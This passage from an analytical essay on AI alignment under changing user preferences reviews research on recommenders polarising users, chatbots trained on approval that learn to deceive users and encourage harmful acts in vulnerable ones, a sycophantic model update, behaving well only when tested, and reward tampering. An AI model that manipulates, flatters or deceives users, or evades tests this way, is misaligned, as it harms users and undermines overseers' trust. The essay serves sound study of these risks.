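| The user's at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user's after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

A company that measures engagement sees only the first row, where the unpenalised long-term recommender is the best of the four. It is the worst in the other two rows because it shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. Adding the penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, but a company might not.

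Companies can't observe their users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model on 7,500 records of earlier sessions to predict how tastes would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. The model correctly ranked the penalised long-term recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated how well the unpenalised one would score by users' initial tastes, predicting 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. Carroll and colleagues note that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing users' tastes, which may not be true in other settings.

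*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a stricter test of whether a recommender exploits its influence. The test compares the recommender's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later preferences. If the two policies recommend different things in any situation, the recommender is exploiting its influence.

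In one simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Each right-wing post makes this user more likely to click on left-wing ones later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although users rarely clicked on them. In the remaining half it collected clicks from a more polarised user. Centrists could not be polarised in this way, and the recommender showed them what they already liked.

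The polarising strategy earned little more reward than a simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most-clicked source, yet repeated training kept producing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the experiment shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such an effect but doesn't measure how strong it is in real people.

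### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, brought the question to chatbots. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it to produce answers more like those that earned a thumbs-up. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. The chatbot learned something harmful in each of four settings:

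| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

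Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so in a further experiment the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background information no longer described these users as gullible.

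Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. Scores often stayed the same even when every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, and when only 2% did, they were indistinguishable from the original model's. A general benchmark is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful answers, so its score can hide the harm, as the average did in the diet trial.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, barely reduced harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about its success and learned to discourage the user from travelling, which is harder to detect. Reading the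 chatbot's reasoning could not replace checking what happened to users, because the reasoning nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user's well-being.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people give feedback like this. The experiments also mostly test influence on ratings, which is broader than influence on preferences. The therapy chatbot exploits a desire the user already has, and the booking chatbot creates a false belief. Only the advice chatbot moves an undecided person towards a choice.

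### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt two days later to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on 28 April.

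OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the effects worse. In its first statement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

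Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on that result and later said this was the wrong decision.

An A/B test already has the comparison group that the diet trial needs. But this one measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly to improve users' ratings. Users were not asked weeks later whether the advice had been good for them.

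Whether the update was misaligned depends on the standard used to judge it. It went against OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". But the update was an improvement according to the immediate ratings of people who tried it. The episode shows that training on approval can produce flattery in a real product. OpenAI reported no measurements of users' preferences before and after the update, so it is unclear whether the flattery changed what anyone wanted.

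OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a personality would help with that, but it wouldn't protect someone who chooses a flattering one.

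### Signs of harm in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated the potential severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or a user handed over moral judgement altogether.

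Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. That would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

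Some transcripts contained signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in some cases, had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, typically by sending a message that Claude had written. Some of these users regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

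The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, since these cases often included regret. User ratings can therefore help detect harm that people recognise, but a delusion that the user still holds counts as a success.

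A company that trained on these ratings alone would reward some of this behaviour. Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. That is better than the raw ratings suggest, but the model didn't reliably discourage such answers.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. That seems right for regret, but the study has no comparison group, so some people with false beliefs might have formed them anyway. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and its ratings were usually within one level of a human's. The share of rated conversations with these problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't tell whether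 Claude changed, its users changed, or people became more willing to confide in it.

### How far conversation changes opinions

Random assignment can show whether a system caused a change in preferences. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the field experiment closest to the procedure above, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters from three American states, and after four weeks of ordinary use randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without that instruction, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

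Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a ballot proposal, these shifts would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. None of seven weekly surveys detected an effect of the hidden persuasion.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered it. After adjusting for this, the estimated effect on those who did hear the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. People in the hidden-persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

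These results are reassuring about secret political campaigns but less so about Alice. Most people rarely discuss basic income with a chatbot, whereas Alice talks to her assistant about food every day, which gives it regular chances to influence her. The researchers also told their chatbot to argue against people's views, which users may resist more than being told not to worry. Because all three groups used a chatbot, the experiment can't detect changes that ordinary use produces in everyone.

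The large effect of the open conversation was measured in a survey immediately afterwards, and such effects usually fade. In a side experiment with 2,922 participants, Velez and colleagues had the chatbot present social media favourably, and about 60% of the effect on opinions remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained at follow-up. In one of its experiments, which tested appeals for charity donations on 2,888 people, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

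*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found that the effect did not fade. The researchers had 53 people rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried, without telling them, to make their judgements more lenient or stricter. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating of acts that the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts it had not discussed in moral terms barely changed.

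This design may not isolate the chatbot's effect. The chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people are asked again, and the comparison acts started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this explanation out, but a larger experiment with the direction of the chatbot's argument assigned at random would be more convincing.

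### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

Most of these studies can't separate changed preferences from changed beliefs. Someone may come to support a basic income only because they now think it would reduce poverty. The earlier finding that conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories more clearly concerns beliefs. Teng and colleagues come closer to measuring values, because people's judgements of each scenario changed while its facts stayed the same, but those judgements might have changed because people started to imagine extenuating circumstances.

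The preferences that matter most for judging an assistant may be those about the assistant itself. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them at random to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. The final analysis of the two experiments with conversations included 944 participants. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they would rather talk to an AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whether or not they had wanted one at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

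This could be learning, since someone who expects a chatbot to be cold and finds it kind has good reason to use it again. Shi and colleagues suggest that such experiences may update people's beliefs about how empathic AI can be.

Learning explains less of what Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered a language model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken its attempts to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,500 had only one conversation. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew, especially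 with the relationship-seeking versions, and people felt less understood. The conversations had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a divergence between "wanting" and "liking". People became more attached to something they enjoyed less, which is hard to explain as learning how good it was. The researchers conclude that ratings collected after brief use overestimate how much people will approve of such a system later. A developer who counts return visits would mistake growing attachment for growing satisfaction.

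An assistant can also become more attractive by making the alternatives seem worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, a 2026 paper that includes a three-week study, reports this effect in its title. Memory may contribute to such changes, but the evidence is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people for five days and found that personalised models changed how participants sought advice and shared information. In Kirk and colleagues' longer study, giving the model access to earlier conversations did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

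The developer can distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in preferences by correcting users' beliefs and asking about their preferences again. At the end of the diet trial, the developer could give everyone accurate information about their own blood pressure and how a year on their present diet would probably affect it. If the users' concern for their health then returned to the other group's level, the assistant had mainly changed their beliefs, and the developer could undo much of the effect by telling them the truth. If their concern stayed low, they probably cared less about their health than they would have without the assistant, and better information would not be enough to change that.

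## What is left of inner and outer alignment

Suppose the diet trial shows that the assistant made people care less about their health, and that telling them the facts does not reverse the change. The distinction between outer and inner alignment was meant to help the developer decide what to repair. If the training objective differs from what the developer intended, outer alignment has failed and the developer should change the objective. If the objective was right but the system learned a different goal, inner alignment has failed and the developer should change the way they train. Both answers assume a fixed target, so it is debatable how much of the distinction still applies without one.

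### The case for keeping the distinction

A personal assistant can have a fixed target even when its users change what they want, just as a thermostat's target is always to bring the room to the temperature on the dial, whatever the setting. The rule "do what each user wants at the moment" covers both Alice and Ben, and it still applies when either of them changes their mind. More elaborate rules, such as "refuse Alice's fast-food orders until she has cancelled her request on three separate days", are also fixed targets. By the reduction theorem, any choice of U turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed reward.

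A defender of the distinction can therefore say that changing preferences make outer alignment harder without making it a different problem, because choosing a standpoint and a rule on influence is part of working out what one wants from the system. On this view, the assistant that soothed Alice is an ordinary case of outer misalignment. Its developers wanted it to help people with their diets but trained it to maximise satisfaction, perhaps because satisfaction is easier to measure.

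Großmann distinguishes two uses of "misaligned", one for departures from a specified target and one for harmful outcomes. Recent definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, belong to the first kind because they cover unauthorised or deceptive behaviour whether or not it does harm. The defence fits this first use. If the developer has written down that the assistant must not soothe people out of their own requests, a judge can find the assistant misaligned in the first week, without waiting to see what happens to Alice's health.

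### Deciding on a target and encoding it

Outer alignment compares the training objective with what the designers intended, so it applies only if they intended something. The designers of a food-ordering assistant may never have considered whether Alice's request in January should bind her in June, in which case the objective has no intention to match on that question. If they did consider it and wanted her to end up satisfied, any fault lies in that intention.

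They also can't settle the matter once for everybody. If Carroll and colleagues are right about Bob and Diana, the rule depends on facts about each person, and those facts keep changing.

The defender can reply that the rule may include a procedure for revising it. Suppose Alice can change her instructions after a week's reflection. If the assistant talks to her throughout that week, the rule needs another clause about what the assistant may say to her, and somebody may later want to revise that clause too. One fixed U can include all these clauses, but someone has to decide on the last one without a further rule to guide the decision.

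The defence is right about the mathematics, but it puts choosing a target and encoding it under one name. Two developers might both build assistants that soothe Alice. The first decided that Alice's later satisfaction is what matters and trained for that. The second decided that Alice's January request should stand, but collected ratings from users after the assistant had already soothed them. The second developer made an encoding mistake, which she would recognise once someone pointed it out. The first encoded her decision correctly, so anyone who objects has to argue with her about what the assistant is for. "Outer misalignment" is a useful name for the encoding mistake, but it makes the disagreement about the target sound like a technical fault.

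### Three goals that look the same in training

This dispute can also affect inner alignment, even though inner alignment compares what the system learned with the training objective rather than with the designers' intentions. An objective can reward the right behaviour throughout training and still leave open which goal the system learns.

Suppose developers train an assistant on people who asked it to refuse fast food and never changed their minds. It could learn to do what users wanted at training time (the *frozen* goal), what they want now (the *current* goal) or what they will approve of afterwards (the *approval* goal). Here is what an assistant with each goal would do when Alice asks for a burger on a bad evening:

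| Learned goal | Before any change | After she recovers and drops the diet | She still wants the diet, but soothing would work on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Current | Refuse | Order | Refuse |
| Approval | Refuse | Order | Soothe her, then order |

The table assumes that the assistant with the current goal doesn't plan to change the user's wants. For a user whose cognitive state stays the same whatever the assistant does, θ₀ = θₜ = θ_H. The reward functions R_θ₀, R_θₜ and R_θ_H are then the same, so the three goals earn equal reward in every conversation, and more data from such users would not help to tell them apart.

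Learning the wrong one of these goals would be *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this as a system behaving in a new setting in a way that fits a different goal from the intended one, while still being capable of achieving the intended goal. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, so it applies to systems that are not optimisers in the original sense.

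Adding a few users who change their minds to the training data may not be enough. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned a point for each apple it collected, lost a point whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training had contained the information needed to avoid this, since it rewarded apples and never shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. This suggests that developers should train assistants on many users who change their minds, at different times and for different reasons.

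The agent had also created the new situation itself by destroying the monsters. An assistant can likewise create a new situation by changing its user. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that should book wherever a person prefers to meet but has learned to book restaurants. When the person no longer wants to meet at a restaurant, the assistant lies to persuade them to do so. So an assistant may influence people because it learned the wrong goal, even if its training objective never rewarded influence.

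Testing with changing users also has a limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a finite record of behaviour may not identify a system's underlying goal if the system can respond to signs that it is being tested. An assistant with the approval goal could behave well with simulated users, who may be easy to recognise, and soothe only real users.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also formally defines goal misgeneralization using a single intended reward R. The agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward under R, as if it were optimising some other reward R′. When Alice changes, R could be either her January reward function or her June one. An assistant that keeps refusing her burgers earns a lot under the first and little under the second.

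This helps when a system does the wrong thing a year after training even though it hasn't changed. If the developers rewarded it for following present wishes and it learned the frozen goal instead, inner alignment failed. If they wanted it to follow present wishes but trained it on a reward model fitted to January's answers, outer alignment failed. If they meant January's answers to bind Alice, the system's refusals are what they wanted.

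### Agreement produced by influence

A comparison of goals at one moment can miss a failure completely. Suppose that Alice's concern for her health has a weight of 0.8 at first, and that the assistant acts as though the weight were 0.2. A year later they agree. This could have happened in several ways:

| What happened | Alice's weight | Assistant's weight | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant learned from Alice | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0 |
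| The assistant moved Alice | 0.8 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0 |
| Each moved towards the other | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.2 → 0.5 | 0 |

Someone who finds a gap of 0 at the end can't tell which of these happened, even with perfect knowledge of both goals. Retraining makes the problem worse. Tomašev and colleagues point out that personalisation commonly targets the preferences it currently infers. If the developer fits a new training objective to Alice's answers after the assistant has changed what she wants, the objective will match what she now says she wants, and the assistant will match the objective. Neither an outer nor an inner failure will show, even though the training data comes partly from the system's own influence.

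The assistant can have this effect without arguing with Alice. Kanwal and Tran cite psychological research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the assistant makes a burger the easiest thing to order on a few evenings when Alice is tired, she may come to like burgers more because she chose them.

The defender can correctly answer that U may penalise this influence, which would make it an outer failure after all. But the judge then needs more than a comparison of Alice's present goal with the assistant's, because U depends on how she came to have that goal. The judge needs a record of both weights over time and an estimate of how hers would have developed without the assistant. Taking the system away can help with that estimate. Kanwal and Tran mention a randomised study before the 2018 US elections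 in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's political polarisation and increased their reported well-being. Measuring how much people agreed with what the platform showed them would not have revealed either effect.

### One hard problem or two

Other critics object to the distinction even when preferences stay fixed. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that it divides one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. Designers who follow it try to write an objective that remains a good guide even when a very capable system does all it can to score well, and then try to make the system care only about that score. Turner expects such a system to look for ways to score well that have nothing to do with what the designers wanted, and he is 95% confident that these will exist for real-world tasks. He thinks it would be better to build an AI that cares about making diamonds than one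 that cares about an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds it will make.

Turner compares reward to a chisel. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and it doesn't have to resemble the values it produces, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Turner's main evidence is human values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to trigger the reward signals in his own brain, although those signals helped to form his loyalty. In the standard terms, his loyalty is an inner alignment failure, even though it is desirable.

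This explains why training an assistant to pursue Alice's approval is dangerous. Alice is the evaluator, so the assistant can easily get a high score by lowering her standards. Turner's view is less helpful about what to aim for instead. A developer who uses rewards to produce an assistant that cares about Alice still has to decide whether caring about her means refusing the burger in June.

One commenter replied to Turner that rewards still have to be right in the ordinary new situations that come up during training, because consistent errors will shape what the system values. If users reward soothing, training will produce an assistant that soothes. The commenter seems right, so the developer can't ignore what the training objective rewards, even if the objective need not express the whole target. Evan Hubinger, who helped to introduce the terms, has conceded part of Turner's point, writing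 later that their biggest mistake was to presume that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned training objective and then a model that optimises it.

### Failures in a system that keeps learning

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, keeps the distinction but offers three ways of drawing it. The simplest is based on behaviour. When a system competently does something undesirable in a new environment, the failure is outer if the original reward function gives that behaviour a high score, and inner if it gives it a low one. Ngo notes that this works badly when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward function to it. The same problem arises when only the user has changed. The developer could extend January's ratings to June by keeping Alice's old standards or by asking what the new Alice would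 have said.

A commenter also asked what "competently" means here, since it can't mean "with high reward" or "desirably". Another suggested that behaviour looks competent when it scores well by some reward function that people find reasonable. By that test, an assistant that correctly follows a user whose goals change might look incompetent to anyone who expected it to have a single goal.

Ngo's second framing defines a system's goals as the internal representations of outcomes that determine how it values those outcomes. The system is misaligned if the outcomes it values for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences. The misalignment is outer to the extent that different rewards in training would have prevented it. This makes the distinction between inner and outer a matter of degree and ties it to the practical question of how to fix the misalignment. But we still need to specify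 when the human preferences are measured.

The third framing suits a personal assistant best because it covers systems that keep learning after release. If better feedback during use would have quickly steered the system away from the harm, Ngo calls it an online outer failure. If the system's goals had become too fixed for feedback to change, the cause lies earlier, in the training rewards or in the system's own tendencies. Ngo doesn't draw a sharp line between a correction that takes ten updates and one that takes a hundred thousand.

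For Alice's assistant, though, the feedback comes from Alice. Once it has soothed her, she rates the soothing favourably, so better feedback would have to come from somebody else or from Alice before she was soothed. Ngo partly anticipates this with a separate category for systems that tamper with their rewards, and says that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering. But Ngo thinks that for most purposes such tampering is similar enough to other misbehaviour to leave within the usual two categories. That may be reasonable when the supervisor is a rater paid to apply the developer's standard, because manipulating the rater doesn't change the standard. But when the supervisor's own preferences are the standard, manipulating her changes the standard as well as the feedback.

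### When better inner alignment makes things worse

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI designed to work like a brain, considers the distinction between inner and outer alignment an excellent starting point but doesn't expect the two problems to have separate solutions. One reason is a dilemma about systems that learn to predict reward and use those predictions to choose plans. If the predictions become perfectly accurate, the system will predict extremely high reward from hacking its own reward signal, and will be motivated to do it. If they stay inaccurate, the system is by definition inner misaligned. Byrnes concludes that designers should judge each update by whether it brings the system closer to what they intended, even if the update makes its reward predictions less accurate.

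The same thing can happen when the objective is based on Alice's approval instead of the reward signal. Suppose the assistant starts out believing that only good advice will please her. As it gets better at predicting her approval, it discovers that soothing her pleases her more. This discovery improves the assistant's inner alignment with its objective but makes its advice worse for her diet. A developer who measured only how well the assistant had learned its objective would record this as progress.

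Byrnes raises another problem that applies even to an assistant with a good goal. An AI might learn to "do what this person wants" while crudely assuming that people have one consistent set of wants. When it later learns that people's goals conflict and depend on the situation, it is unclear what its own goal refers to. It could be the frozen, current or approval goal. The assistant might settle on one of them years after training ended, without a new instruction or any fault in its original rewards.

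A commenter on Byrnes's argument compared this to how people form life goals, which can outlast the needs that led to them. Committing to the wrong goal is risky, but so is leaving everything open, because nobody knows what other goals will form later. Byrnes largely agreed. He is more hopeful about methods that inspect a system's internal workings, which could let designers compare its goals directly with their intentions. For Alice's assistant, such methods could show which of the three goals it has learned and might also reveal plans to change her, but they could not show which goal it ought to have.

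### Why assume that the system has a fixed goal

Inner alignment also makes sense only if the trained system has a goal to compare with the objective. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks why so many writers on alignment imagine an AI with a single final goal that controls all its abilities and that nothing inside it can ever change. People's goals often change, they sometimes welcome the change, and they became far more capable than other apes without a single fixed goal. An AI more like a person might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion. It might still be a serious danger, but nostalgebraist thinks it would be less hopeless to align than one with a fixed goal.

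Rob Bensinger, replying to the post, expects unstable goals to become stable. His example is a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and has very different goals in each form. The woman will want to chain up the wolf, or the two may agree to pursue a compromise, since both do better that way than by endlessly undoing each other's work. A changing agent can prefer stability at every stage, even if the stages disagree about whose goal to keep. A later reviewer of the discussion thought this pull towards a fixed goal would be tiny, if it existed at all, compared with the pull towards goals that people actively specify.

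In another reply to the same post, Quintin Pope proposed treating values as a distribution that depends on the situation and shifts as the system meets new situations. Two such distributions can partly overlap, so alignment can be partial. This fits Alice and her assistant fairly well, because she cares more about her health after a visit to the doctor than late on a Friday. Inner alignment is then a matter of how much their distributions overlap and in which situations. But overlap at one time has the same weakness as a gap of 0, since the assistant can increase it by changing her values.

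Changing goals would not be enough to make an assistant safe. One commenter pointed out that a mind whose aims keep shifting would still pursue things that are useful for most aims, such as resources. An assistant that is open to persuasion could also be persuaded by the wrong people, as the experiments on goal drift showed. A fixed goal can be flexible if it is "do what Alice currently wants". Such an assistant would resist having that rule replaced, but it would follow her from the diet to the burger without changing its own goal. Whether a fixed goal is a problem therefore depends on what the goal is and whether the developer can still correct a mistake in it.

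### Diagnosing Alice's assistant

We can now use the assistant that soothed Alice into being content with fast food as a test case, under three sets of choices about the target.

Under the first, Alice judges everything at the end, and the assistant may influence her in any way she later endorses. Under the second, she judges on the day of her first request, and the assistant may not influence her by dulling her concerns. Under the third, the judge is Alice as she would have become without the assistant, and the assistant may influence her only in ways she would have accepted had it told her beforehand. Suppose that without the assistant, Alice would have relaxed her diet to allow one burger a week.

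| Question | Alice at the end | Alice at the start | Alice without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the soothing assistant misaligned? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the training objective match the target? | Yes | No | No |
| Should it order the burger she now asks for? | Yes | No | Once a week |
| Does it pursue its training objective? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does that objective create an influence incentive? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
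| Would it be misaligned if it never soothed her, but drifted into filling orders she still wanted refused? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdict on inner alignment is the same in every column because neither the objective nor the learned goal depends on whose evaluation the judge uses. The influence incentive is also the same, since it depends on what the best policies would do to Alice and on how she would have developed without them. Drift counts as misalignment in every column because Alice wants the orders refused at the start and at the end, and without the assistant she would still have wanted all of them refused except the weekly burger. The judge can report these three results before anyone agrees on the target.

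The verdict on outer alignment changes, and the overall verdict changes with it. Someone who says that the assistant has "an outer alignment problem" has therefore rejected the view that Alice's final satisfaction is what counts, and should say so. Under the other two sets of choices, training the assistant to pursue her satisfaction more faithfully would make it worse.

Those two sets differ on the weekly burger, but the first repair under either is to stop rewarding the assistant for satisfaction it produced by soothing her. A developer who rejects final satisfaction as the target can start on that repair before choosing between the two sets.
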